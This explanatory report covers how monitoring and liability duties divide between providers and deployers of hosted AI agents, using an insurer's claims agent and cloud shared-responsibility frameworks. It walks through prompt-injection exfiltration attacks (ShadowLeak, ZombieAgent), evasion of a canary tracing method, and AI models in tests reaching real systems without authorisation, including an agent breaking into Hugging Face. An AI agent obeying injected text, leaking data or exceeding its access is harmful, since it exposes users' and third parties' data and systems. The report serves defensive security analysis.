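# Dividing monitoring duties between AI providers and deployers when agents run on the provider's servers

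## Hosted agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. At each step the model picks an action, such as searching a database, sending an email or running a program, and ordinary software carries it out. Businesses can build agents themselves or rent them. A rented agent usually runs on the servers of another company, the provider. The deployer is the organisation that configures the agent, gives it access to data and systems, and uses it for its own purposes.

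The deployer of a hosted agent answers to customers and regulators for much of what the agent does, but the agent runs on machines the deployer does not control, and the deployer may see only the records the provider chooses to pass on. The provider holds those records but may not know which actions the deployer's business would consider wrong. For example, a €400 payment looks the same in a log whether or not the claim behind it was genuine. These services are also new, so their customers have little settled practice to copy. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) dates from September, and Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* still describes that service as a beta.

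### How an agent works

There is no generally accepted definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes features that agents commonly share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. The European Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent must be able to take in information from its environment and act in ways that may affect that environment. Action is central to both descriptions. A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only once somebody relies on it, whereas an agent with a payment tool can move money before anyone reads its output.

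The model cannot do this alone. It receives text and produces text, and, as Anthropic puts it in *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own". To act, it needs tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes, and a harness, which is the software around the model that feeds it instructions, carries out its requests and returns the results. A run goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the task and the list of tools.
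2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "look up policy 4471".
3. The harness carries out the call, or passes it to the system that can, sometimes after asking a person for approval.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit.

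OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle as the core of every agent. If the deployer's program runs the cycle, every tool call passes through that program before it is executed. But if the cycle runs on the provider's servers, a single request can lead to several web searches before the deployer receives any response, with the model reading each result and choosing whether to search again.

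IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy, both of which a deployer can adjust. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can also change it. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person steps in. Human oversight can range from approving every action to letting the agent work alone, possibly with an audit afterwards. A common compromise for payments is to require approval only above a set amount.

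Many tasks also require a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent runs commands and handles files. *Scaling Managed Agents*, by Anthropic's engineers, describes problems that arose when the harness, the sandbox and the log of the run shared one container, a self-contained package of software on a server. If the container failed, the log was lost. To find a fault, engineers had to open a container that often held customers' data. The model's code also ran beside access tokens, the digital keys to other systems, so an attacker could reach them through prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. Anthropic separated the three parts and kept the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. The separation also allows different companies to run the parts.

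### Four hosting arrangements

| Arrangement | Who runs the loop | Who runs the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Self-run agent | Deployer | Deployer, or a firm it hires |
| Split hosting | Provider | Deployer, or a firm it hires |
| Full hosting | Provider | Provider |
| Finished application | The application's vendor, or a provider behind it | The vendor, or a company behind it |

With a self-run agent, the deployer runs everything except the model, which it reaches over the internet. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide to its code library for building agents, describes this setup, in which the harness handles approvals, tracing and recovery, and the deployer can keep audit logs and human review on infrastructure it trusts. This is not a hosted agent, because the deployer runs the agent loop, but it gives deployers a baseline for measuring what they give up by using one.

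A deployer that uses a provider's harness does not have to maintain it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) gives an example. One of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to rush its work as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so Anthropic's engineers added a correction to the harness. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have this habit, so the correction became unnecessary. A provider that runs the harness makes such changes for all its deployers. However, this means the provider can decide to change the software that controls a deployer's agent, although OpenAI offers versioned access to new harness features.

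In split hosting, the provider runs the agent loop and the deployer runs the tool calls in its own environment. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which Anthropic puts each session in a queue and a worker, a program on the deployer's machines, claims it. The model requests tool calls from Anthropic's side, and the worker runs each one locally and posts the result back. Files can stay in the deployer's environment, but the inputs and outputs of every tool call still go to Anthropic, because the model needs them to decide what to do next. The deployer maintains the sandbox's software and network restrictions, though it may delegate part of that job to another company. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* names Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel as sandbox suppliers.

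Under full hosting, the provider runs both the harness and the sandbox. In OpenAI's *Architecture*, a guide for developers, the deployer specifies the files, software packages and network access, and OpenAI creates and manages the sandbox. Some actions still take place on the deployer's side. When the deployer writes its own functions, its code receives each call, runs it and returns the result. The harness can also call outside tools directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A single run may therefore include a web search on the provider's machines and a payment on the deployer's.

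Under full hosting, Anthropic also keeps the conversation history, sandbox state and outputs on its servers until the customer deletes them. It therefore does not offer the service under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider, with stated exceptions, stores none of a customer's inputs and outputs after processing. Customers who need zero data retention can run the whole service on their own infrastructure, which is close to running the agent themselves.

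A deployer that buys a finished application with an agent inside adjusts the product through settings and does not see most of the underlying system. Notion, which makes workplace software, runs its Custom Agents on Anthropic's hosted service. Teams can assign work to Claude from a task board and get documents or code back. Asana and Atlassian have used the same service to build agents into their project-management products. A firm that uses one of these products may have no contract with Anthropic.

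### The parties

The model developer trains the model. The provider runs the agent and is often also the model developer. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both host agents built on their own models. The deployer puts the agent to use. The user gives it tasks or approves its actions, and may be the deployer's employee or customer. An affected third party is a person or organisation outside the contract whose systems, data or interests the agent's actions affect.

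Companies often hold more than one of these roles. Notion is a deployer to Anthropic and a provider to its own customers, so a fault in one of its agents could involve two contracts and three sets of records. IMDA's map of the field has even more roles, with separate places for platform providers, application developers and tool suppliers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes the provider of a model from the provider of the system built on it, and notes that the system's deployer may also be its provider. An insurer that builds an agent on a hosted service might therefore count as a "provider" under European law even though another company runs the servers.

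Affected third parties have the weakest position, because they neither chose the agent nor agreed to its terms. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Although this was not a commercial deployment, commercial hosting has the same weakness, because two companies contribute to the set-up and a mistake between them can expose outsiders' systems to intrusion.

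### Four duties and three kinds of record

People discussing who is "responsible" for an agent tend to treat four duties as one. Recording means keeping an account of what the agent did. Detecting means noticing, from that account or other evidence, that an action was harmful or not allowed. Notifying means telling those who need to know, such as a customer, a regulator or the owner of a damaged system. Answering for harm means bearing the consequences, such as compensation or fines.

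A company can perform one of these duties well and fail at the next. For example, a provider may store a flawless record that nobody reads, or a deployer's fraud team may spot a bad payment without telling anyone outside the firm. Anthropic's *Security model* divides the work under split hosting and requires the customer to manage the session content that reaches its own environment. Anthropic can detect unusual use of the key that connects the customer's worker, but it cannot know that the key has leaked, so a customer that suspects a leak has to revoke the key.

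On the last duty, IMDA is firm that organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. It also warns that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control. It advises deployers to settle obligations in the contract and ask for features such as logs of tool calls. It says deployers that cannot get these features should consider another solution or restrict the agent's access to sensitive data. Large buyers can follow this advice, but small ones may have to choose between accepting the provider's standard terms and using a much less useful agent.

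The duty to record covers several things, including the session record, which is the full ordered record of one agent run: instructions, model outputs, tool calls, results and approvals. Anthropic's version is an append-only log, meaning the software adds entries without rewriting earlier ones. The session record can be longer than the text the model received at any one step, because the harness may summarise or drop earlier material when a run grows too long. Anyone using the record to explain a bad decision therefore has to work out which parts of it the model received at that step.

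An audit log is a record of who did what and when, which an organisation keeps as evidence for security, compliance or investigation. It covers people as well as agents, so an employee's decision to raise a payment limit belongs in it even if no agent was running at the time. Telemetry is the stream of measurements that software sends to a monitoring system as it runs, such as how long each step took and how many calls failed. It can show that a run was unusual, but it often lacks the content that would explain why.

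### An insurer's claims agent

Insurance claims are a realistic setting for these duties. In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims for food spoiled in power cuts. According to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, seven agents work on claims under 500 Australian dollars, checking things such as the policy's cover, the weather and signs of fraud. A person then makes the payment decision. Allianz's German pet insurance goes further, with 49.7% of claims processed fully automatically in 2025, according to the company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In January 2026 Allianz announced that it was developing claims agents with Anthropic for areas such as motor and health insurance.

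Suppose another insurer, a mid-sized European company selling household and motor policies, goes one step beyond Nemo by letting an agent pay small claims itself. It chooses full hosting, so the provider, which also developed the model, runs the loop and sandbox and stores the session record. The insurer writes the agent's instructions and connects four tools.

| Tool | What the agent can do | Where the action takes place |
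|---|---|---|
| Shared claims mailbox | Read messages and attachments, send replies | The insurer's email system |
| Claims database | Look up policies and claims, without changing them | The insurer's private network |
| Web browser | Open public web pages | The provider's sandbox |
| Payments | Pay a claimant up to €500 without approval | The insurer's payment system |

The insurer's own code receives each payment request and checks the amount. Any request above €500 goes to a claims handler, who approves or refuses it. The claims handlers are the agent's users, and they work in the same mailbox. The database holds names, addresses, bank details and medical reports from motor accidents. Policyholders have a contract with the insurer but none with the provider, which makes them third parties to the hosting agreement. The third parties also include the other drivers in those accidents, the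 repair shops that send invoices and the owners of the websites the agent visits.

In a typical claim, a policyholder writes that a power cut has ruined the contents of a freezer and attaches a receipt for €180. The agent finds the policy, searches the web for a report of the power cut, pays the claim and sends a reply. No one at the insurer has to read the message first. Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can write to it, so an attacker could send a forged invoice that contains a prompt injection as well as false figures. The €500 limit applies to each payment and the insurer has set no daily total, so twenty wrong payments of €450, or €9,000 in all, would pass the check.

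## What each party can see while a hosted agent works

A company can directly observe events that happen on its own machines or pass through them. For everything else, it depends on what other companies tell it. The freezer claim is a small job for the insurer's agent, but the work takes place on several companies' machines, so the evidence is spread across them.

### One claim, event by event

The insurer writes the instruction that starts the session and has a copy of it, and the provider receives it to run the model. The model then reasons about what it needs, such as the policy and a report of the power cut. This reasoning happens on the provider's servers, so the insurer can read only what the provider returns. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic streams events to the customer's application during the run and keeps a history that the customer can fetch later.

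Next, the agent reads the policyholder's email and looks up the policy, both on systems the insurer runs. The insurer's own logs can show that someone used the agent's access to open a message or run a query, but may not show which session did so or why. For many outside tools, Anthropic uses a proxy that fetches the credentials from a secure vault and makes the call, so the insurer's email system might record little more than an authorised connection. The provider receives the contents of the email and the policy data, because both go back to the model as results. A driver whose medical report is in the same database cannot tell whether the agent opened it.

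The web search for the power cut, by contrast, leaves from the provider's sandbox and doesn't pass through the insurer's network. The website's owner can log the page requested, the time and the network address the request came from. That address leads to the provider, and many of the provider's customers probably share it.

The work returns to the insurer's own code and payment system for the payment. The provider records the amount in the model's request and the result the insurer's code sent back, but it cannot check whether the money arrived. If the bank rejected the transfer an hour later, the provider's record would still show a successful payment.

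Finally, the provider deletes the sandbox. Anthropic stores the session log outside the sandbox, so the log survives. However, a program in the sandbox may have taken actions that did not appear in the output it returned to the model. Evidence of those actions is lost unless the provider saved the sandbox's files, and the insurer cannot examine the machine.

| Event | Provider | Deployer (the insurer) | Affected third party |
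|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Full text | Full text | Nothing |
| Model reasoning | Everything the model writes | Whatever the provider returns | Nothing |
| Mailbox read | The request and the message | An entry in its email logs | The sender knows what they sent, but not who or what read it |
| Database query | The query and the data returned | The query in its database logs | Nothing |
| Web request | The address requested and the page returned | Nothing directly | The website's owner sees the request and the provider's network address |
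| Payment | The amount requested and the reported result | The request, the check and the transfer | The claimant sees the money arrive |
| Deletion of the sandbox | The deletion and anything saved beforehand | Nothing directly | Nothing |

### How hosting changes the view

The insurer's view is limited mostly because it chose full hosting. The other arrangements move the web request and the sandbox to different machines, which changes what the insurer can see and what a website's owner can learn from a network address.

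| Arrangement | What the deployer observes directly | What the provider or model developer observes directly | Whose network address a website's owner is likely to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-run agent | Every event, though only the reasoning that the model developer returns | The text of each call to the model | The deployer's |
| Split hosting | Activity in its sandbox and its own systems | Instructions, reasoning, and the inputs and outputs of tool calls | The deployer's or its sandbox supplier's |
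| Full hosting | Activity in its own systems | Everything except what happens inside the deployer's systems | The provider's |
| Finished application | Settings, results and activity in its own connected systems | The vendor sees most of the run; a model developer behind it sees calls from the vendor's account | The vendor's, or that of a company behind it |

Claude Managed Agents is a useful comparison because it is available in three forms. Anthropic sees the most under the first, full hosting, but a host can still struggle to interpret what it sees. In the product's original design, Anthropic found that a software bug, a lost data packet and a failed container all looked the same in the event stream.

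Anthropic points out that in the second form, split hosting, the customer's own network rules and audit logging cover the commands the agent runs. Split hosting also creates blind spots for Anthropic, which does not inspect the sandbox's software and so could not detect that an attacker had tampered with that software. It also cannot see what the customer's worker does with session content after receiving it.

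The two views can differ, for example, in what they show of the agent's memory files. Anthropic keeps the main copy, and the sandbox works from a local one. Other processes in the sandbox can change the local copy even if the agent has read-only access. The agent may then act on text that does not match Anthropic's copy.

Even when a customer hosts the sandbox, Anthropic can still connect to the MCP servers that supply outside tools. It contacts them directly, or through a tunnel if they are private. A customer that wants its own worker to handle these calls has to wrap the servers as custom tools.

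In the third form, the customer runs the whole service and stores the session history, so it can see about as much as it could with a self-run agent. Anthropic presumably sees only the text of the model calls.

These choices also affect people outside the contract. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about using public evidence to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They concluded that outsiders have fewer traces to work with when agents move from cloud hosting to the deployer's own machines. Many of the most informative traces, such as model telemetry, are private in any case. Their methods are exploratory and untested on a confirmed case. Moving the agent to the deployer's machines may help a single affected website, because the deployer's own network address is a better clue to who is running the agent than an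 address shared by all of a provider's customers.

### ShadowLeak

*ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware in September 2025, describes an attack that relied on the deployer being unable to see the agent's web requests. It exploited a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources before writing a report, and that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. The researchers sent an email containing a hidden prompt injection to a mailbox that also held an employee's personal details. When the user asked the agent to research that day's emails, it read the hidden instructions and sent the employee's name and address to a server the attacker controlled. The user did not have to open the malicious email, and nothing about the leak appeared on the screen.

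The researchers' early attacks failed, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests. The agent displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped them improve the attack. Providers therefore have a security reason to show deployers only part of the reasoning they record, even though deployers need that reasoning to investigate mistakes.

The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a business's web gateway, device monitoring and browser policies, which cover its own network and devices, could not inspect it. Radware (2025) stated that the attack left no network-level evidence and was nearly impossible for a business customer to detect. A customer could still have found the malicious email in the mailbox, but only if it had known to look. Radware sells security products, including protection for AI agents, and its account describes a demonstration rather than a theft from a real customer,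 but neither point changes the route the data took.

Earlier attacks, such as EchoLeak and AgentFlayer, sent data out through the user's browser. They relied on the user's interface displaying content that the attacker controlled, such as an image, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. To load the image, the browser sent a request from the user's device, so the company's security tools could inspect or block the request. Software makers could also limit what the browser loaded. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, reports that Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023 and that OpenAI added a first check on web addresses that December. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open from OpenAI's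 servers.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports, and Bugcrowd passed it to OpenAI the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. For the six or seven weeks between the report and the fix, customers depended on OpenAI to find any real attacks, because their own network tools could not detect them.

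According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it could open a web address only exactly as it had received it, and could no longer add a user's data to it. Radware found a way around this restriction and reported it on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains that a web address can carry private data to a site that logs it. OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard looks for requests that would send information from a conversation to a third party. When it finds one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. The safeguard covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. A confirmation message gives the user direct evidence of an attempted leak, but only if OpenAI's software detects the attempt.

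The insurer's agent has the same risky combination of a mailbox that strangers can write to and a browser on the provider's servers. A forged invoice could trick the agent into sending a claimant's bank details to an outside website, and the €500 payment limit would not prevent this. If the insurer hosted the sandbox, its web requests would pass through the insurer's own network, where the insurer could log or block them. Anthropic's customers can also restrict the agent's web tools to a list of approved domains. This lowers the risk but does not give the insurer an independent record of the traffic.

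### Tracing an agent to its owner

The owner of an affected website, by contrast, can see the agent's requests but not the customer behind them. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this the observability gap. The site's records do not identify the model vendor, the session or the account. The vendor has records linked to accounts, but it does not know which sessions to examine because it cannot see what the agent did outside the vendor's systems.

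In July 2026, an agent in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. The source of the attack became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

Investigators can already trace agents by combining company records, payment trails and legal orders, but they have to start afresh with every incident. The paper proposes a faster method that uses a canary, a distinctive signal that someone plants where the agent will read it. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim. The process has four steps:

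1. The authority places a canary in content it expects the agent to read, such as a made-up reference number in a support message.
2. It notes when the agent read the content, then sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the model inputs of all sessions that were active in that window.
4. The search produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. The vendor can warn or suspend an account itself, or give the results to the authority.

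The vendor runs the search internally, so the authority does not see unrelated customers' sessions. If the agent answers messages, the authority can easily plant the canary by writing to it. If the agent chooses its own destinations, the authority has to predict where it will go next.

An exact code works well when the agent's operator is not trying to hide. The researchers recovered every reference code they planted in conversations. Some codes on web pages never reached the model because ordinary software had shortened or summarised the page. A dishonest operator could remove the codes by rewording all incoming text.

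For dishonest operators, the researchers use features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. Each feature is common, so the authority secretly chooses *k* of them from a list of *n*. The vendor counts a session as a match if its classifier finds at least *m* of the chosen features. In one conversation test, *n* was 30, *k* was 5 and *m* was 3. To be certain of avoiding a match, an operator who knew the list but not the choice would have to remove *n − m + 1* features, or 28 of the 30, which would probably also remove information the agent needs.

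The table gives results with five planted features. In the rephrasing test, the operator reworded everything without knowing which features were planted. In the targeted test, the operator knew the five features and rewrote any it found.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
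| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting defeated the method in most conversations, but with nine planted features, the method found 84.7% of marked conversations after the same attack. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which would make many tasks harder.

False matches may be a bigger problem for a large vendor. If 100,000 conversations were active in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 false matches. A stricter test that required six of nine features cut the rate to 0.2%, but it would still produce about 200 false matches, and it missed a fifth of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues present the result as a list of leads for an investigator, and a vendor should not suspend an account on this evidence alone. If the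 agent kept returning, repeating the process with new features could shorten the list.

The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking challenges, so the method's accuracy on a vendor's live logs is unknown. The marked web pages and hacking sessions may also have been easier to find because they were longer than the unmarked ones.

The method assumes that the agent's software runs on the operator's machines, where the provider cannot observe it. Full hosting could make tracing simpler, because the provider can also record outgoing web requests. A website's owner might then need to supply only the address and time of a suspicious visit, without a canary. Tracing takes an extra step when the agent runs through a finished application. For example, if the agent belonged to a Notion customer, Anthropic's search would lead to Notion's account, and Notion would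 then have to search its own records. The method fails if the operator runs the model on its own machines, if the agent never reads the canary, or if the provider has not kept its logs.

### How privacy promises narrow the provider's view

Under zero data retention, the provider still processes the full text of each request, and automated filters can check it. However, the provider cannot go back and search earlier prompts for a canary or compare them with later requests.

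However, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep the text of flagged sessions for up to two years. These records preserve evidence of problems the filters recognised at the time, which would probably not include a mistaken €450 insurance payment.

Customers can also misjudge how much data the provider stores. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers with a zero-retention arrangement can still use features it doesn't cover, such as the code execution tool, which may leave their data on Anthropic's servers for up to 30 days.

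In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless when each request is viewed alone.

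By default, Anthropic's staff cannot open the conversations the company retains. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each access. A provider may therefore hold evidence of an incident that none of its staff have seen.

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many businesses objected to the new data retention requirement. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had difficulty using the models with confidential data, and Microsoft restricted its internal use. Anthropic replied that some of the misuse it had found involved stolen customer credentials and was hard to detect without monitoring. Monitoring could therefore also benefit the customers whose credentials were stolen.

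In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It combines automated monitoring with storage that the customer controls, and the customer decides who reviews flagged activity. Anthropic is introducing the safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, though 30-day retention remains standard for Anthropic's most capable models. OpenAI had announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, a month before Anthropic's announcement.

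Customer-controlled storage protects confidential data, but it could make tracing harder. Chocron and colleagues assume that a dishonest operator cannot alter the vendor's logs. If the only lasting copy of those logs is in the operator's own cloud account, that assumption may fail unless the system prevents the operator from changing or deleting the copy.

Zero data retention is not available for the insurer's fully hosted agent, but deleting sessions can have a similar effect. If the provider let customers delete sessions at any time, as Anthropic does, the insurer could erase the provider's record of a disputed payment and lose its own access to that record.

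## How cloud shared-responsibility frameworks divide the work

Whether the provider or the insurer should keep a lasting record of a disputed payment depends on how they divide the work of running the agent. For years, cloud companies have usually answered similar questions with a shared-responsibility framework, a published table that assigns each security or governance task to the provider, the customer or both. Several of these frameworks now cover AI, and one from May 2026 covers agents in detail. They define who builds and protects a system more clearly than who monitors it while it runs.

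### The original cloud rule

Amazon Web Services' *Shared Responsibility Model* distinguishes security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. Amazon protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services, and customers protect what they put there. For example, a customer that rents a virtual server has to update the server's operating system and configure its firewall. A customer that rents only storage leaves the operating system to Amazon but still manages its data and decides who can open it.

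The division of work between provider and customer therefore depends on the type of service. The US National Security Agency's guide *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) describes three types.

| Service | What the customer rents | What the provider secures | What the customer secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Virtual servers, storage and networks | Physical equipment and the separation between customers | Operating system, applications, network rules, data and access |
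| Platform | An environment for running its own programs | Equipment, operating system, networks and platform software | Its own code, the service's settings, data and access |
| Software | A finished application, such as email | Equipment, operating system, networks and the application | Settings, data and access |

The customer always keeps some duties, which Microsoft lists as data, accounts, access management and endpoints (devices such as laptops and phones).

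AWS uses "shared" narrowly, for tasks that Amazon and the customer each perform on their own part of the system. Both install security updates, for instance, but Amazon updates its infrastructure and the customer updates its own operating system and applications. If an attacker gets in through the customer's outdated application, the missed update was clearly the customer's task.

The rule also assumes that the customer is in control. NSA describes cloud platforms as systems that "do what they're told" by customers, with no human oversight on the provider's side. If a customer opens a database to the whole internet by mistake, the platform carries out the instruction. NSA says providers are not responsible for detecting when someone exploits a customer's mistake, so customers should train their own staff to hunt for intruders. Customers often expect more protection, and the 2024 data thefts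 from customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, led to a dispute over which precautions were the customers' responsibility.

The assumption of control fits hosted agents less well. The insurer tells its agent to handle claims, but the model chooses which web pages to open and what to write in a reply, and the provider's harness carries out those choices. Some errors still fit the old rule. The insurer made a mistake by setting no daily limit on total payments, and if that let twenty wrong payments through, the provider would have had no duty to notice, by the agency's reasoning. Responsibility is harder to assign when a forged invoice sends the agent to an attacker's website, because the insurer connected a mailbox that strangers can write to, the model followed the hidden instructions, and the request left from the provider's sandbox.

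AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* nevertheless applies the ordinary rule to Amazon's own agent-hosting service. For Bedrock, Amazon's wider AI service, AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* says that Amazon handles incidents in the service itself and customers handle those in the parts they are responsible for. This division works once someone knows whose part an incident is in. With the forged invoice, finding that out would require both the insurer's mailbox and the provider's session record.

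### Microsoft's layers and Google's "shared fate"

Microsoft adapts the cloud rule to AI by sorting tasks into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and makes it available to other software. The application layer is the service people use, including its plugins and connections to data. The usage layer covers what people do with that service. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, although a provider may let customers adjust some of the controls.

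Microsoft explains in an e-book on AI security that with a finished product such as Copilot, the customer manages how its staff use the service and secures the data that goes in and comes out. A customer that builds its own application on Microsoft's platform has to secure the application as well. A customer that brings its own model and rents only infrastructure has to secure the model too.

Prompt injection has to be handled at more than one of these layers. Microsoft calls for a safety system at the platform layer to filter harmful instructions, and another at the application layer to inspect what passes through plugins and data connectors. Its general cloud guidance, however, makes customers accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks". Customers who use a finished application may have few ways to do this, as ShadowLeak, the attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, shows. A business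 could have refused to connect its staff's mailboxes, but it could not have inspected the agent's web requests or improved the filter that missed the hidden instructions.

Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished applications and build their own only when they have to, because this leaves them with less responsibility and requires less expertise. This is sensible advice for a firm without security engineers. However, a deployer usually sees least of an agent when it runs inside a finished application, so a business that follows the advice has less evidence that the provider is doing its share.

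Google Cloud accepts the division of tasks but argues that it doesn't do enough to improve customers' security. Every service has different settings, and most cloud breaches result from customers getting them wrong. Under Google's alternative, "shared fate", customers keep their duties but Google helps with them. It offers ready-made secure configurations, monitoring products and a programme, still in preview, that connects customers with cyber-insurance from Munich Re and an Allianz company. A provider that took this approach to hosted agents might ship payment tools with a daily limit on by default, which would have cut short the insurer's twenty wrong payments.

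Google Cloud also admits that the two sides' responsibilities in incident management "aren't easily defined", since many investigations need close collaboration from the provider. Its remedies mostly apply before an incident, and they include no rule about which records a provider must hand over once an investigation begins.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's five layers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to extend the cloud rule to agents. Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM contributed to it, and at least one of them hosts agents.

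The framework has five layers, two more than Microsoft's. The additions are meant to cover industry-specific regulation and the supply chain behind the model. A matrix shows the customer's part in each layer under different operating models. The table below leaves out the column for general AI platforms, which is almost the same as the one for agent platforms.

| Layer | Main subjects | Customer's part: finished application | Customer's part: agent platform | Customer's part: infrastructure |
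|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Regulation, policies, staff training | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| Information | Data, access rights, what agents may retrieve and keep | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application | The agent's design, tools and safety controls | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Computing power and the environment in which agents run | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
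| Model provider | Training data, testing, known weaknesses of the model | Not applicable | Shared | Customer-owned |

The insurer's fully hosted agent is closest to the agent-platform column. The provider has its own row in every layer, and its entry is always "provider-managed", even where the customer's entry is "customer-owned". CoSAI defines "provider-managed" to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer, and "customer-owned" to mean that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. Taken literally, both labels can't apply to the same layer. Each label probably describes only that party's part of the layer, but if so, the matrix does not show where the two parts divide.

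More detailed tables assign individual tasks, distinguishing the accountable party, which answers for a task, from the responsible party, which carries it out, and from parties that only support it. The central rule is "exactly one accountable party per activity". CoSAI also describes eight roles that companies can fill. The insurer's provider would fill four, because it develops the model, serves it, supplies the platform and runs the agent software. The insurer would be the application developer, the governing organisation and the user.

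CoSAI's framework illustrates the rule with an example in which a prompt injection gets past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems apart, and the application developer for the safeguards and data access controls. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and maintaining incident procedures. The parties can then ask which layers' controls failed and who has to repair each one, instead of arguing about fault.

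Which control failed first is a better question, but answering it takes evidence. If the same attack hit the insurer's agent, the sequence of tool calls that would show this would be in the provider's session record. CoSAI complains that investigations stall when nobody owns detection, yet its appendix on incident response consists of a sample prompt for having an AI system work out who owns detection, containment and the later stages.

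### Monitoring under the framework

One row in the framework directly covers usage monitoring, making the customer's organisation accountable and giving the AI service provider a supporting role. The row concerns staff who use services such as ChatGPT outside formal business applications. This assignment is reasonable for some purposes, since an employer can monitor its own network for visits to those services. It fails in a case like ShadowLeak, where the data left from OpenAI's servers.

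That row doesn't fairly apply to the insurer's claims agent, which is a formal application, but the guidance for agent applications is similar. CoSAI expects organisations to set the business rules and monitor tool usage, agentic providers to build the permission system, and platform providers to secure the connections. The insurer can monitor its payment tool, but it would need the provider's records to monitor the web browser.

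The framework gives providers some related duties. Once an agent works under human approval or supervision, its provider has to supply reliable monitoring capabilities that the application developer can configure. Platform providers have to offer controls over how long logs are kept, and agent platforms supply monitoring dashboards. These duties nearly solve the problem, but they don't guarantee that deployers get the records they want. For example, a dashboard could count failed runs but omit the web addresses the agent visited.

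CoSAI is more specific about what telemetry an agent should produce. The table applies CoSAI's list to the insurer's agent and shows who would hold each item.

| Telemetry | Who holds it for the insurer's agent |
|---|---|
| Agent identity and session | The provider; the insurer's own logs may not show which session made a request |
| Tool calls and their parameters | The provider; the insurer sees only calls that reach its own systems |
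| Reasoning, if available | The provider |
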